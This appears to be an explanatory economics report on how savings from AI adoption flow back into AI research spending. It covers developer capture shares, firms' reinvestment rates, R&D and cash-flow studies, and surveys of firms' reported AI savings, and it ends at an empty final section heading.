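# How savings from AI feed back into spending on AI research

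## How a saving from AI can become spending on AI research

A firm that starts to use artificial intelligence (AI) may pay less to produce the same output. It can pass this saving on to customers through lower prices, to staff through wages or to owners through dividends, or it can spend the money on more AI or on research. If part of the saving ends up in AI research, at that firm or another, the next AI models may be better and may save other firms more. This is an economic feedback loop, in which better AI raises income, the income pays for more research and computing power, and these make AI better.

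The share of savings that returns to AI research affects how fast AI will improve, because progress costs money. Companies train their models with growing amounts of compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models), and they pay researchers to find algorithms that get the same result with less of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which more capable AI raises output, output finances compute, and compute raises capability again. "Output" can mean a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is clearly already operating within single companies. If much of every saved dollar returns as research spending, AI companies could keep growing on what their customers pay them, but if only a few cents return, they will depend on investors or on profits from other businesses.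 Cunningham and colleagues list capital among the things that may limit compute, along with electric power and the growth of the wider economy. They also expect economic loops to operate more slowly than the loop in which AI helps researchers write better algorithms. Whether all these loops together could make progress accelerate by itself depends on how strongly each step in them affects the next.

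### Four routes

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in a podcast interview that his company had cut its customer-service staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 after AI agents began handling customer conversations, CFO Dive reported. The pay of those roughly 4,000 people, minus the cost of the agents, is an example of a saving from AI. Benioff did not say in that remark what happened to the money. A saving like this, or even the prospect of one, can lead to spending on AI research in four ways.

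The firm can keep the saving and spend part of it on its own AI research. Adopting firms, which use AI in their business but do not build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), seldom do this. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) and the Census Bureau run an official US survey of business research and development (R&D). The 2022 sample represented about 1.1 million companies. Of these, 29,990 carried out research of any kind in the country, and 3,960 carried out AI research, according to NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. Not all such research helps to build better frontier models. An insurer's work on a better program for sorting claims counts as AI research in the statistics, but it may contribute nothing to the next frontier model.

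Far more firms pay for an AI tool. Their money goes to an AI developer, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI whose main business is building and selling frontier models, and the developer spends part of that revenue on research. A dental practice that pays for a chatbot therefore contributes a little to the next model, even if it has no research staff and no interest in research.

AI can also cut the cost of the developer's own research, for instance when coding agents help a researcher run more experiments in a week. This saving doesn't depend on payments from customers, and it may raise or lower the research budget. Suppose the cost of doing the same research falls by 10 per cent. If the developer responds by doing 20 per cent more research, its budget grows by 8 per cent; if it does only 5 per cent more, its budget shrinks by 5.5 per cent. It does more research in both cases, so the budget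 alone is a poor guide to how much this route adds to progress.

Finally, investors can advance money because they expect savings later, even if no firm has saved anything yet. Cunningham and colleagues judge that outside investment, rather than current revenue, finances most of what AI laboratories spend. This money can arrive years before the savings, and it can stop if investors change their minds. Some of it also returns to the investors, since Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains. The money can also go unspent for a while. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic held cash and short-term investments equal to more than nine tenths of the $141.1 billion it had raised by then, according to the share prospectus quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A research budget funded by such advances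 is therefore evidence of what investors hope for, but only weak evidence that savings from AI already pay for AI research.

### Where the money leaves the loop

In a competitive market, the adopting firm may not keep its saving for long. Rivals buy the same tools, prices fall, and the saving passes to customers, who can spend it on anything. Workers may get a share through higher wages. FCLTGlobal, an organisation that promotes long-term investing, considers the case where the firm keeps the gain and lists three uses for it: rewards for executives, dividends and share buybacks for the owners, and reinvestment in the business. FCLTGlobal counts retraining workers as reinvestment, so only part of the reinvestment is research.

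Developers lower their prices too. Anthropic said in September 2026 that a task cost about 40 per cent less with its Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The customer then keeps more of the saving on each task, and the developer collects less. Whether the developer's revenue falls depends on how many more tasks customers buy.

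Some of the money firms spend on ordinary AI subscriptions also never reaches research, though this is less obvious. For the adopting firm, a subscription is an operating expense and involves no research. The developer spends part of the fee on research, but the rest pays for running the model, marketing and resellers' commissions. At most firms, subscriptions make up nearly all AI spending. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow", with subscriptions as the main item. The amounts are also small. The *AI Survey Appendix*, which summarises a survey of finance chiefs, reports that firms' expected investment in AI for 2026 had a median of $35,000 and a mean of $8.3 million. A few very large firms account for that gap, and even the mean is only about 0.24 per cent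 of the sample's mean revenue of $3.5 billion.

### What company accounts record

Three entries in a company's books matter for following the money, and they overlap in awkward ways.

Research spending is what a firm spends on R&D in a given year. NCSES counts basic research, applied research and development as R&D, and defines development as using existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes (*Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*). Most of the money goes to paying employees. Of the $681 billion that companies paid for domestic R&D in 2023, $339 billion went to salaries, wages and benefits and another $83 billion to stock-based pay (NCSES, *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*).

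Capital spending buys assets that last for more than a year, such as data centres and chips. Under the NCSES definitions, research expense excludes the purchase of a research machine but includes its yearly depreciation. Suppose a hypothetical developer buys chips for $100 million, writes them off evenly over five years and uses them for research 60% of the time. Its research expense rises by $12 million a year for five years. The investment therefore appears in research spending late and spread over several years, and adding research spending to capital spending counts part of it twice. In 2023 the companies in the survey spent $910 billion on capital, including $38 billion on assets for domestic R&D.

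The cost of serving customers, which accountants call cost of revenue, covers inference, which means running a finished model to answer paying customers' requests. According to Tom's Hardware's description of Anthropic's accounts, the company's research spending is mostly compute for training and for research into new models, plus internal use of its own model, Claude. A chip that serves customers in the morning can run experiments at night. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost, so the split between research and service in its accounts depends partly on a choice that outsiders cannot check.

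### A hypothetical example

The capture share and the reinvestment rate link a saving from AI to spending on research. The capture share is the fraction of the value AI creates for its users that the developer collects as revenue. The reinvestment rate is the fraction of an extra dollar of saving or revenue that goes to research, and it can differ between the adopting firm and the developer.

The elasticity of Y with respect to X is the percentage change in Y that follows a 1 per cent change in X, with everything else held fixed, or (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y). If a firm's research spending rises by 0.5 per cent whenever its revenue rises by 1 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. Multiplying this elasticity by the ratio of research spending to revenue gives the reinvestment rate. A firm that spends 10 per cent of its revenue on research and has an elasticity of 0.5 will therefore put 5 cents of an extra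 dollar of revenue into research.

Now let S be a firm's saving, counted before it pays for the AI. The firm pays a share c of it to the developer, which spends a share d of that revenue on research. The firm retains the rest, (1 − c), and spends a share b of it on research of all kinds, of which a share a concerns AI. New AI research is then

S × [cd + (1 − c)ba].

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI saves a firm $100 (S). The AI developer receives $20 of this (c = 0.2) and spends $8 of it on AI research (d = 0.4). The firm keeps the other $80 and spends $8 of it on research (b = 0.1), including $2.40 on AI research (a = 0.3). In total, $10.40 of the saving goes to AI research.

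| Use of the $100 | Amount | Of which new AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's research | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Developer's other costs and profit | $12.00 | none |
| Adopting firm's AI research | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Adopting firm's other research | $5.60 | none |
| Lower prices, wages, payments to owners and everything else | $72.00 | none |
| Total | $100.00 | $10.40 |

Most of the research spending in this example comes through the developer, even though it receives only a fifth of the saving, because each dollar it receives leads to 40 cents of AI research, compared with 3 cents for each dollar the adopting firm keeps. The total is therefore sensitive to c, the developer's share of the saving. If c were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the total would fall from $10.40 to $4.85.

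The figure of 3 cents per dollar may be too high. According to NCSES totals, US companies that performed or funded R&D in 2023 had domestic sales of $14.0 trillion and spent $62.4 billion of their own money on domestic AI research, or less than half a cent per dollar of sales. At that rate, the $80 would lead to about 36 cents of AI research instead of $2.40. The comparison is rough because firms must spend most of their sales revenue on wages and supplies but are free to use a saving as they like, so they may well devote more of it to research. But the survey also includes technology companies with large AI laboratories, which raise the average.

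The formula covers only the two routes that begin with an adopting firm's saving. Cheaper research at the developer and advances from investors are additional, and neither is a fixed share of S.

### Which terms can be observed

Accounts and official surveys give averages that can stand in for a, b and d. For c, outsiders can see the developer's revenue but not the value it should be compared with. S appears in almost no accounts.

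The AI share of research, a, was about a tenth for companies in the United States in 2023, according to official figures. AI accounted for $62.4 billion of the $635.5 billion of research that companies both paid for and performed domestically. NCSES warns that more than half of the AI estimate comes from imputation and reweighting, which fill in for companies that did not respond. It gives the same warning about the 2022 estimate of $33.4 billion. Some of the near doubling is surely real, but we cannot tell how much from the data.

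The ratio of R&D to sales is a starting point for estimating b. In 2023 it was 5.1 per cent across the companies in the NCSES survey and 14.6 per cent among software publishers. But these are averages over all sales, and b concerns what a firm does with an extra dollar. To estimate b, a researcher has to observe how a firm's spending changes when its cash or costs change for a reason unrelated to its research plans.

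The same problem is worse for the developer's rate, d, because investors' money and customers' payments fund the same research budget. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, more than its revenue of $1.16 billion. Dividing that spending by revenue gives over 100 per cent, which can't be the share of each dollar of revenue that the company reinvests.

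There is only indirect evidence about the capture share, c. Cunningham and colleagues think that developers' revenue is probably a small share of the value AI creates. They cite an online experiment by Brynjolfsson and others, which asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. It found that the benefit to users was well above what the companies earn, which suggests that c is low for consumers. Businesses can measure what a tool saves them, and may pay developers a larger or smaller share of the value than consumers do.

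The saving is the hardest part to measure, because firms don't record the costs they would have had without AI. Much of the gain may not be a saving at all, since a firm that uses AI to produce more with the same staff benefits without cutting its costs. In the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), finance chiefs rated their motives for investing in AI on a scale from 0 to 4, and they put production efficiency and labour productivity above cuts in labour or other costs.

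Survey estimates also vary with the question asked. In the *AI Survey Appendix*, executives said AI raised labour productivity by 1.8 per cent on average in 2025. A column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, puts the rise at about 0.6 per cent for the same year, based on the changes in revenue and employment that firms attributed to AI. Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and over 80 per cent of the firms reported that AI had no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. This suggests that S was still close to zero for most firms.

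## What econometric studies of firms show about research, cash and cost

Hall and Lerner (2009) write in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* that the ideal experiment for measuring firms' reinvestment rates would be to give them extra cash and see whether they invest it or pass it on to shareholders. Without such experiments, researchers rely on statistical methods, which make it hard to isolate the effect of cash. A firm whose products sell well has more cash but also better reasons to develop the next product, so the cash may not be why its research budget grows.

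### When extra cash leads to more research

Outside money often costs more for research than for other investment, so a firm's research may depend on how much cash it has. In the simplest theory of corporate finance, cash makes no difference, because a firm with a promising project but no cash can borrow or sell shares. Hall and Lerner give several reasons for the higher cost. Inventors know more about a project's chances than investors do, and they can't explain it fully without informing competitors, so investors ask for a higher return to cover the projects that fail. Lenders want collateral, and a failed research project leaves little to sell. Collateral may be less of an obstacle than it was, since Kerr and Nanda, in *Financing Innovation*, review a growing body of later work that finds a role for debt.

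An extra dollar therefore matters most to a firm that has run out of its own money. If a firm has $10 million in cash and its good research projects cost $6 million, it already funds all of them, and another million changes nothing. If its good projects cost $15 million, it has to fund the last $5 million with more expensive outside money, and it will drop the projects that aren't profitable at that higher cost. Extra cash would let it carry out some of those projects.

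*R&D and Internal Finance* (Himmelberg and Petersen, 1991) studied 179 small American manufacturers in high-tech industries from 1983 to 1987. These firms were probably in the second position. They had an average of 237 employees at the start. Hardly any of the firms paid dividends, and in a typical year they issued no new shares. The study compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as better management. When a firm's cash flow (counted before research spending) rose by a dollar, its research spending rose by about 20 cents in the same year and its investment in plant and equipment by about 48 cents.

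To check whether cash was only a proxy for good prospects, the researchers controlled for sales growth and the stock market's valuation of the firm. The estimated effect of cash on research fell from 20 cents to 16, so most of it remained, although these two measures don't capture everything a manager knows about the firm's future.

The estimate of 20 cents may also be too low for a saving that recurs every year. Researchers are expensive to train and may take what they know to a competitor if the firm dismisses them, so a careful manager won't hire more of them because of one good year. Himmelberg and Petersen therefore isolated the lasting part of cash flow using instrumental variables, a method that keeps only the variation in cash flow that other data can predict. This raised the estimated elasticity of research spending with respect to cash flow from 0.355 to 0.670, which at the sample's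 averages means about 36 cents of research per dollar of cash flow.

For a small technology company short of cash, 36 cents per dollar is a reasonable first guess at b, the share of a retained saving that goes to research of all kinds. Little of that would be AI research. If AI's share of the extra research matched its share of American corporate research in 2023, about a tenth, each dollar kept would lead to less than 4 cents of AI research, or about $2.80 on the $80 the firm kept in the earlier hypothetical example.

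### Why mature firms respond less

Most of the money that AI could save is at much larger and older companies. Early studies of large American corporations found no relation between cash and research, and Himmelberg and Petersen think this is because such companies usually generate more cash than they need for investment.

In *Financing Innovation and Growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) compared young and mature listed American companies in seven high-tech industries, including drugs, software and electronic components, from 1990 to 2004. They counted a firm as young for 15 years after its share price first appeared in a standard database. Their model predicts how research spending should change from year to year at a firm that can get all the finance it wants. For such a firm, cash flow and share issues should add nothing to the prediction. The two added little at mature firms, but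 at young firms research spending rose with both, by enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s.

Mature firms can also keep their research budgets steady by drawing on cash reserves in bad years and adding to them in good ones, which helps them avoid both dismissals and hasty hiring. Hall and Lerner cite direct evidence that American companies relied heavily on cash reserves to do this during the stock market boom and bust of 1998 to 2002. A mature firm that saves $50 million with AI may therefore add the money to its reserves, at least at first. If it later expands its research, it will probably do so because it sees more projects worth doing.

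Companies don't always spend money from investors on research either. Martinsson (2009), in *Equity Financing and Innovation*, repeated the test by Brown and colleagues on about 700 high-tech companies in ten European countries from 1995 to 2004. Newly listed companies in both Britain and continental Europe raised large sums from shareholders in the late 1990s. Research spending rose with share issues at the British companies, but at the continental ones Martinsson found a link to cash flow and none to share issues. At older companies in both samples, research spending relative to assets was almost flat or fell slightly throughout the boom.

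Anthropic and OpenAI are young companies with enormous research budgets, a combination that was rare in the samples above. *The sensitivity of R&D investments to cash flows* (Cincera, Ravet and Veugelers, 2015) offers the nearest comparison, because it covers the companies that spend the most on research worldwide. Research spending responded more to cash flow at the younger companies than at the older ones, though this pattern was stronger in the European Union than in the United States. An extra dollar of revenue therefore plausibly raises research more at a young AI developer than at an established technology company, but we can't work out how much more from a coefficient estimated on manufacturers with a few hundred employees.

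Economists also disagree about what these coefficients mean. Hall and Lerner report in their survey that research spending generally responds more to cash flow in the United States and Britain than in continental Europe. One explanation is that outside funding is especially expensive for American and British firms. Hall and Lerner consider it perhaps equally likely that firms in countries with large stock markets react more to signs of future demand. For ordinary capital investment, the link with cash flow that economists found in the 1980s had almost disappeared by the early 2000s, so estimates from the 1980s may well be too high for firms today.

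Unlike a cash windfall, a lasting fall in costs from AI raises the profit on every unit the firm sells, which makes it more worthwhile to develop a better product. The cash-flow studies are designed to isolate the effect of cash from such changes in prospects, so they may understate how much research follows an AI saving. But if a firm expects its rivals to adopt the same tools and drive prices down within two years, it should treat the saving as temporary, and Himmelberg and Petersen's lower figure of 20 cents is the better guide.

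### Tax credits and the price of research

Governments change the price of research whenever they change its tax treatment, and this gives economists something closer to an experiment. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002), in *Do R&D tax credits work?*, used tax changes in nine countries between 1979 and 1997. For each country and year they calculated the user cost of research, which is the yearly return before tax, including the loss in value of the research, that a project must earn to be worth doing. For one type of research spending it is

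user cost = (r + δ) × (1 − A<sub>d</sub> − A<sub>c</sub>) / (1 − τ),

where r is the real interest rate, δ the share of its value that the research loses each year, τ the corporate tax rate, A<sub>d</sub> the tax saved through deductions per dollar spent, and A<sub>c</sub> the tax credit per dollar spent. Suppose the tax rate is 25 per cent and firms can deduct research spending at once, so that A<sub>d</sub> is 0.25. Without a credit, the tax terms cancel and the user cost is r + δ. A credit of 10 cents per dollar multiplies it by 0.65/0.75, or about 0.87, which is a fall of 13 per cent.

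Bloom and colleagues estimated that a 10 per cent fall in the user cost of research raises the amount of research by about 1 per cent in the short run and by just under 10 per cent in the long run. The delay is consistent with firms needing time to find and train researchers. With a long-run elasticity close to −1, the amount of research grows about as fast as its price falls, so the firm's own spending on it hardly changes. Bloom and colleagues also found signs that companies move research to countries where it has become cheaper, so some of the growth in one country may not add to the world's total.

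More recent studies of individual firms have found larger responses. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) lists results by Rao (2016) for the United States, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) for Canada, and both Guceri and Liu (2019) and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023) for Britain. Both British studies examined a 2008 reform that raised the size limit below which firms qualified for more generous tax relief. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared firms just below the limit with firms just above it. These firms should be alike in almost everything except their tax relief, so the relief probably explains any jump in research spending at the limit. Guceri and Liu instead compared changes in research spending at firms that gained from the reform with changes at firms that did not.

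| Study | Tax change | Rise in research spending when its after-tax price falls by 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Rao | Changes to the US federal credit | 2 per cent |
| Guceri and Liu | UK size limit, 2008 | 1.6 per cent |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | UK size limit, 2008 | 4.1 per cent |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Canadian credit, 2004 | 0.7 to 4.6 per cent |
| Appelt and colleagues | 19 OECD countries, 2000–2021 | 0.5 per cent |

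Two careful studies of the same reform produced estimates of 1.6 and 4.1, so no single number here should be trusted on its own. The 0.5 per cent in the last row is lower because different kinds of firm respond differently to price. Appelt and colleagues estimated these differences by combining firms' answers to official research surveys with tax records. For each 1 per cent fall in price, spending rose by more than 1.5 per cent at small and medium-sized firms that do relatively little research, but hardly at all at large, research-intensive firms. The British studies looked at firms near the size limit, whereas large companies dominate the national totals. Over the whole economy, a dollar of tax relief was associated with about 60 cents of additional research.

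Cash again seems to be part of the reason. Appelt and colleagues found especially strong effects at young firms, which have the most trouble raising money. Small firms also responded more than large ones in their spending on research staff and materials, but not on machinery and buildings, which a firm can pledge as collateral or sell. A tax credit both lowers the price of research and leaves the firm with more money, and the extra money may matter more to a small firm than the lower price.

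These elasticities do not apply to AI savings in general. A tax credit rewards a firm only if it does research, whereas a bank that saves money on customer service can spend it on anything, and its researchers cost as much as before. The user-cost estimates are relevant when AI makes research itself cheaper, as it may inside AI laboratories. But they are based on modest price changes at ordinary companies, and the result for large, research-intensive firms is a reason not to assume that research budgets will grow.

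### Expected sales

Firms also do research because they expect to sell the results. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, tested how strong this motive is using data on drugs in the United States. As the large post-war generation grew older, the potential markets for some kinds of drug grew and others shrank, for reasons unconnected with drug companies' finances. They estimated that a 1 per cent larger potential market led to 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs in that category. Dubois and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used newer data and methods and estimated an increase of 0.23 per cent for the same 1 per cent growth in the market. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size is very uncertain, since even the low end of the first estimate is 17 times the second. Both studies counted new drugs, so neither shows how much of their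 revenue firms put into research.

This motive may matter more for AI research than what the adopting firm does with its own savings. If hospitals find that an AI tool cuts their paperwork, developers can expect more hospitals to buy it and may spend more on research in advance, even if the hospitals spend nothing on research themselves. The comparison with drugs is limited because a patent gives a drug company years to earn back its costs. AI developers replace their models and cut prices much faster, so a larger market may bring them less profit per dollar of research than it brings a drug company. But an AI developer can sell one general-purpose model in many markets at once.

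### Firms that have adopted AI

Studies of firms that invest in AI avoid some of these analogies, but they make cause and effect harder to separate. *The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, summarises work by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson on around 2,000 companies between 2010 and 2018. Companies that invested more in AI saw stronger growth in sales, employment and market value. This growth appeared to come from new and additional products, and little of it from cutting costs. If that is still true, estimates based on cost savings will miss much of the gain.

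*Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, reports on research that used 15 years of data on AI-skilled employees at listed American companies. An increase of one standard deviation in AI investment (roughly the typical difference between firms) was associated with about one percentage point of extra productivity growth per year from 2018 to 2024. The gains built up over several years. If research budgets follow those gains, they will respond even later, so a study that checks budgets a year after adoption may find no effect.

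Baslandze and colleagues found that most firms mainly buy AI subscriptions. The less typical firms that employ AI specialists often hire them to build something of their own, and some of this work is itself research. In such a firm, more AI investment and more product innovation may refer to the same project, and the research comes before any saving. Causation could also run the other way, because a growing company with spare cash can afford to hire scarce AI staff.

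Schatsky argues that firms gain more when they use AI to innovate than when they use it to cut costs. His own evidence can't settle this, because he interviewed 30 executives from his professional network about 22 uses of generative AI that they believed had helped their business, and did not ask about costs, savings or extra revenue. Of these uses, 91 per cent reduced the labour needed for a task, and about 36 per cent gave the firm new products or capabilities. He bases his claim about innovation on earlier research, including work by Babina and her co-authors and a 2012 study of information technology in general.

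The interviews are more useful for showing that saving labour may produce no cash. At the accounting and consulting firm Aprio, AI frees about 20,000 working hours every four months. The firm plans to use them to grow without adding people, so its wage bill stays the same and any extra money must come from new clients. Novo Nordisk, the drug company, used the time its writers saved on clinical documents to take back work it had paid outside agencies to do. That does reduce its payments to the agencies, and it could in principle put the money into research.

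A direct estimate of b for AI adopters would compare the change in their research budgets after adoption with the change at similar firms that did not adopt. Budgets for listed American companies are public, because accounting rules have required them to report total research spending since 1974. It is harder to find firms that adopted AI for a reason unrelated to their prospects. Early adopters are likely to have more engineers, more cash and larger research programmes than other firms, so their research spending might have grown faster even without AI.

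## What firms that use AI report saving, and where they say the money goes

Managers can see savings that company accounts don't show, so several research groups and consulting firms have asked them how much AI saves and what they do with the gain. The answers vary widely. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) reported that 96 per cent of American organisations investing in AI had seen some productivity gain from it. In a survey taken a few weeks later, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that 89 per cent of firms had seen no effect on productivity in three years.

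### How much firms say they save

Baslandze and colleagues come closest to measuring the saving directly, because they asked finance chiefs how AI had changed specific items in their accounts, including costs. Most of the executives answered in November and December 2025. They chose from ranges, such as a fall of 1 to 5 per cent, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of those ranges. The table counts firms with at least 500 employees as large.

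| Change that executives attributed to AI | Large firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2026 (expected) | Small firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per worker | −0.03% | −0.28% | −0.06% | −0.36% |
| Operating costs other than labour | +0.03% | −0.32% | +0.16% | +0.09% |
| Number of employees | −0.01% | −0.70% | −0.01% | +0.08% |
| Revenue | +1.04% | +1.83% | +0.54% | +1.82% |
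| Output per worker | +2.10% | +3.06% | +1.67% | +2.97% |

In 2025, AI barely cut the average firm's costs. At a large firm with $1 billion of operating costs besides labour, a rise of 0.03 per cent is $300,000. These costs presumably include AI subscriptions, so the saving before paying for the AI (S in the earlier formula) was probably somewhat larger. The difference must be tiny at a typical firm, because Baslandze and colleagues put the median firm's AI spending in 2025 at $2,000 in an earlier version of the paper.

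Output per worker rose by about 2 per cent while labour costs hardly moved. As at the accounting firm Aprio, saved hours bring in money only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people. Revenue rose, but by less than output. Baslandze and colleagues think most of this gap reflects a delay, since staff still spend much of their time experimenting with the tools. As evidence, they note that the productivity gains executives reported for 2025 are close to those implied by their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026. But the same executives made both estimates, so optimism could also explain the match. The researchers list optimism among the weaknesses of their data.

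Firms' reasons for investing in AI also suggest that the gain comes mainly as revenue. Firms that invested largely to develop products had about 0.8 percentage points more productivity growth in 2025 than other firms in the same sector that invested in AI. The difference was about the same for firms that wanted to reach customers better, but there was no measurable difference for firms that wanted to cut labour costs.

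Yotzov and colleagues found even smaller effects in the four-country survey of almost 6,000 executives mentioned earlier, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, more than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment. The researchers put the average rise in productivity at 0.29 per cent over three years, counting a small gain as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5 per cent. They defined productivity as sales per employee, which misses some savings, such as Novo Nordisk's lower payments to outside agencies.

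In May and June 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Only 6 per cent attributed 5 per cent or more of profit to AI and also called its value significant. Savings were more common inside single departments. Where firms used AI in managing their supply chains, about four in ten respondents said it had lowered costs there, mostly by 10 per cent or less. Where firms used it in knowledge management, about a quarter said the same. A saving of 8 per cent in one department can easily go unnoticed in a whole company's results, particularly if another department pays for the AI.

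Bain & Company, another consulting firm, compared firms' savings with their targets. It surveyed executives at 951 companies with revenue of more than $100 million, according to The Star's *AI savings misses should make executives uncomfortable* (2026). Bain & Company's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* reports that 37 per cent of companies had aimed to cut costs by 11 to 20 per cent, but nearly 40 per cent of those that measured the result saved between 0 and 10 per cent. These percentages probably refer to the costs of the activities a company automated, because the other surveys would have shown a 10 per cent fall in the total costs of many large companies.

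The lowest figure comes from the research firm Gartner, and TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) reports it in two ways. According to the headline, 3 per cent of organisations achieve cost savings through productivity, but according to the text, 3 per cent exceed their savings targets that way. A firm that planned to save $5 million and saved exactly that would not count under the second version, so the figure is hard to use as an estimate of how many firms save money. TechSpot also cites a January 2026 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 56 per cent of 4,454 chief executives had seen neither cost nor revenue benefits from AI. That leaves at most 44 per cent with some benefit, which is not far from McKinsey's 37 per cent.

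### Why the surveys disagree

| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered |
|---|---|---|
| EY | 500 senior American decision-makers | Any productivity gain, at organisations investing in AI |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels, 97 countries | Any contribution to operating profit; costs within departments |
| Bain & Company | Executives at 951 companies | Cost cuts from automation, compared with targets |
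| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 American finance executives | Costs, revenue and jobs, over one year |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Almost 6,000 senior executives, four countries | Sales per employee and jobs, over three years |

The surveys' results probably differ mostly because their questions did. EY counted any gain and asked only about organisations that were investing in AI, so a law firm whose partners draft letters a little faster would count towards the 96 per cent. The same firm could truthfully tell Yotzov and colleagues that its sales per employee hadn't changed. Both kinds of answer appeared in McKinsey's survey, where 80 per cent of respondents who use AI at work said it had made them personally more productive, but only 37 per cent saw any effect on their organisation's profit. Bain asked about automation in general, including software robots that predate generative AI, so part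 of the saving it measured doesn't come from AI as the term is now used.

Surveys are likely to differ on how much firms save with AI, since they differ widely even on how many firms use it. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78 per cent of American firms used AI, but they cite a Census Bureau survey that put the share at 18 per cent in December 2025. They attribute such gaps to differences in timing, wording, the mix of firms and the incentives of the people who answer.

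The surveys also reached different people. Yotzov and colleagues warn that impostors can make up as much as 80 per cent of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups, such as senior executives. They used unpaid panels, and Atlanta Fed staff checked the identities of the American members. EY hired an outside vendor to run its survey online and doesn't explain in its release how the vendor recruited people or checked who they were. This is a reason to trust the central banks' figures more, though it isn't evidence of fraud. McKinsey surveyed people at all levels, many of whom may never see their company's accounts.

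Weighting survey answers made little difference where researchers tested it. When Baslandze and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the American economy and gave large employers more influence, the average productivity gain that executives reported for 2025 fell by 0.1 percentage points. McKinsey weights its answers by each country's share of world GDP, which corrects for having too few respondents from a country such as China, but not for having too many who are enthusiastic about AI. EY interviewed 50 people in each of ten industries, so private equity counts as much as manufacturing, and the overall result represents neither the average firm nor the economy.

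Three of the sponsors sell advice on using AI. This doesn't always inflate their figures, since Bain published disappointing results and McKinsey a flat one. Their commercial interest is clearer in how they explain the results. Bain concludes that companies should redesign their processes, McKinsey finds that its "high performers" redesign their workflows, and both firms sell help with such work. Their numbers on missed targets are therefore more credible than their accounts of what successful companies did differently, which also rest on comparisons between firms that may differ in many other ways.

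The answers to Baslandze and colleagues' survey deserve the most weight in estimating S because they concern costs directly. However, they describe the end of 2025, and AI agents have spread since then. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations using agents beyond the pilot stage grew from 27 to 40 per cent within a year. The share reporting any effect on profit stayed flat over that year, so there is little sign of a jump in savings by mid-2026.

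### What firms do with the gains

EY asked organisations that had gained from AI what they did with the gains. Its release reports that 47 per cent put them into existing AI and 42 per cent into new AI capabilities, while 41 per cent strengthened cybersecurity, 39 per cent invested in R&D and 38 per cent trained staff. Only 17 per cent had cut jobs. HRD's *Just 17% of employers reducing headcount amid AI gains* adds that 34 per cent used the gains to hire people from outside.

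These seven shares add up to 258 per cent, so respondents ticked between two and three boxes on average. They did not have to give amounts. Suppose a firm gains $10 million from AI, spends $100,000 of it on research and pays most of the rest to shareholders. It would count as much towards the 39 per cent for R&D as a firm that spent a $10 million gain entirely on research. The release gives no figures for lower prices, dividends or higher profits, which are the main ways for savings to leave the loop.

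A productivity gain may also be time rather than money. A firm that "reinvests" its gains in training may just be letting staff spend their freed hours on a course. Gartner's survey is more informative because it gives a share. TechSpot reports that 21 per cent of the time AI freed went to more innovative work. Research is only part of innovative work, and AI research is a much smaller part. If firms divided money the same way, the share of a retained saving that goes to research (b in the formula) would be well below 21 per cent, but they may divide money differently from time.

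The two most popular answers in EY's survey concern AI, but a firm that buys more subscriptions leaves the research to the developer. "New AI capabilities" could mean either another subscription or a system that the firm builds itself. In an earlier wave of the same survey, 64 per cent of senior leaders said their organisations were building custom AI in-house, up from 56 per cent a year before (EY, 2025). Much of this work probably consists of connecting a purchased model to the firm's own documents, which can help the firm without producing knowledge about how to build better models.

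Baslandze and colleagues give rough figures for how firms split AI spending between buying and building. In a follow-up question with 183 answers, large firms expected to spend 55 per cent of their 2026 AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training, 31 per cent on developing or adapting their own systems, and 13 per cent on hardware. The median large firm planned to spend $300,000 on AI. At 31 per cent, that leaves about $93,000 for in-house development, which is probably less than one AI engineer costs in a year. Small firms devoted 24 per cent of much smaller budgets to in-house development. The typical adopter therefore has hardly any research budget for savings to increase, though some very large companies do serious AI research.

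### Rising budgets and rising bills

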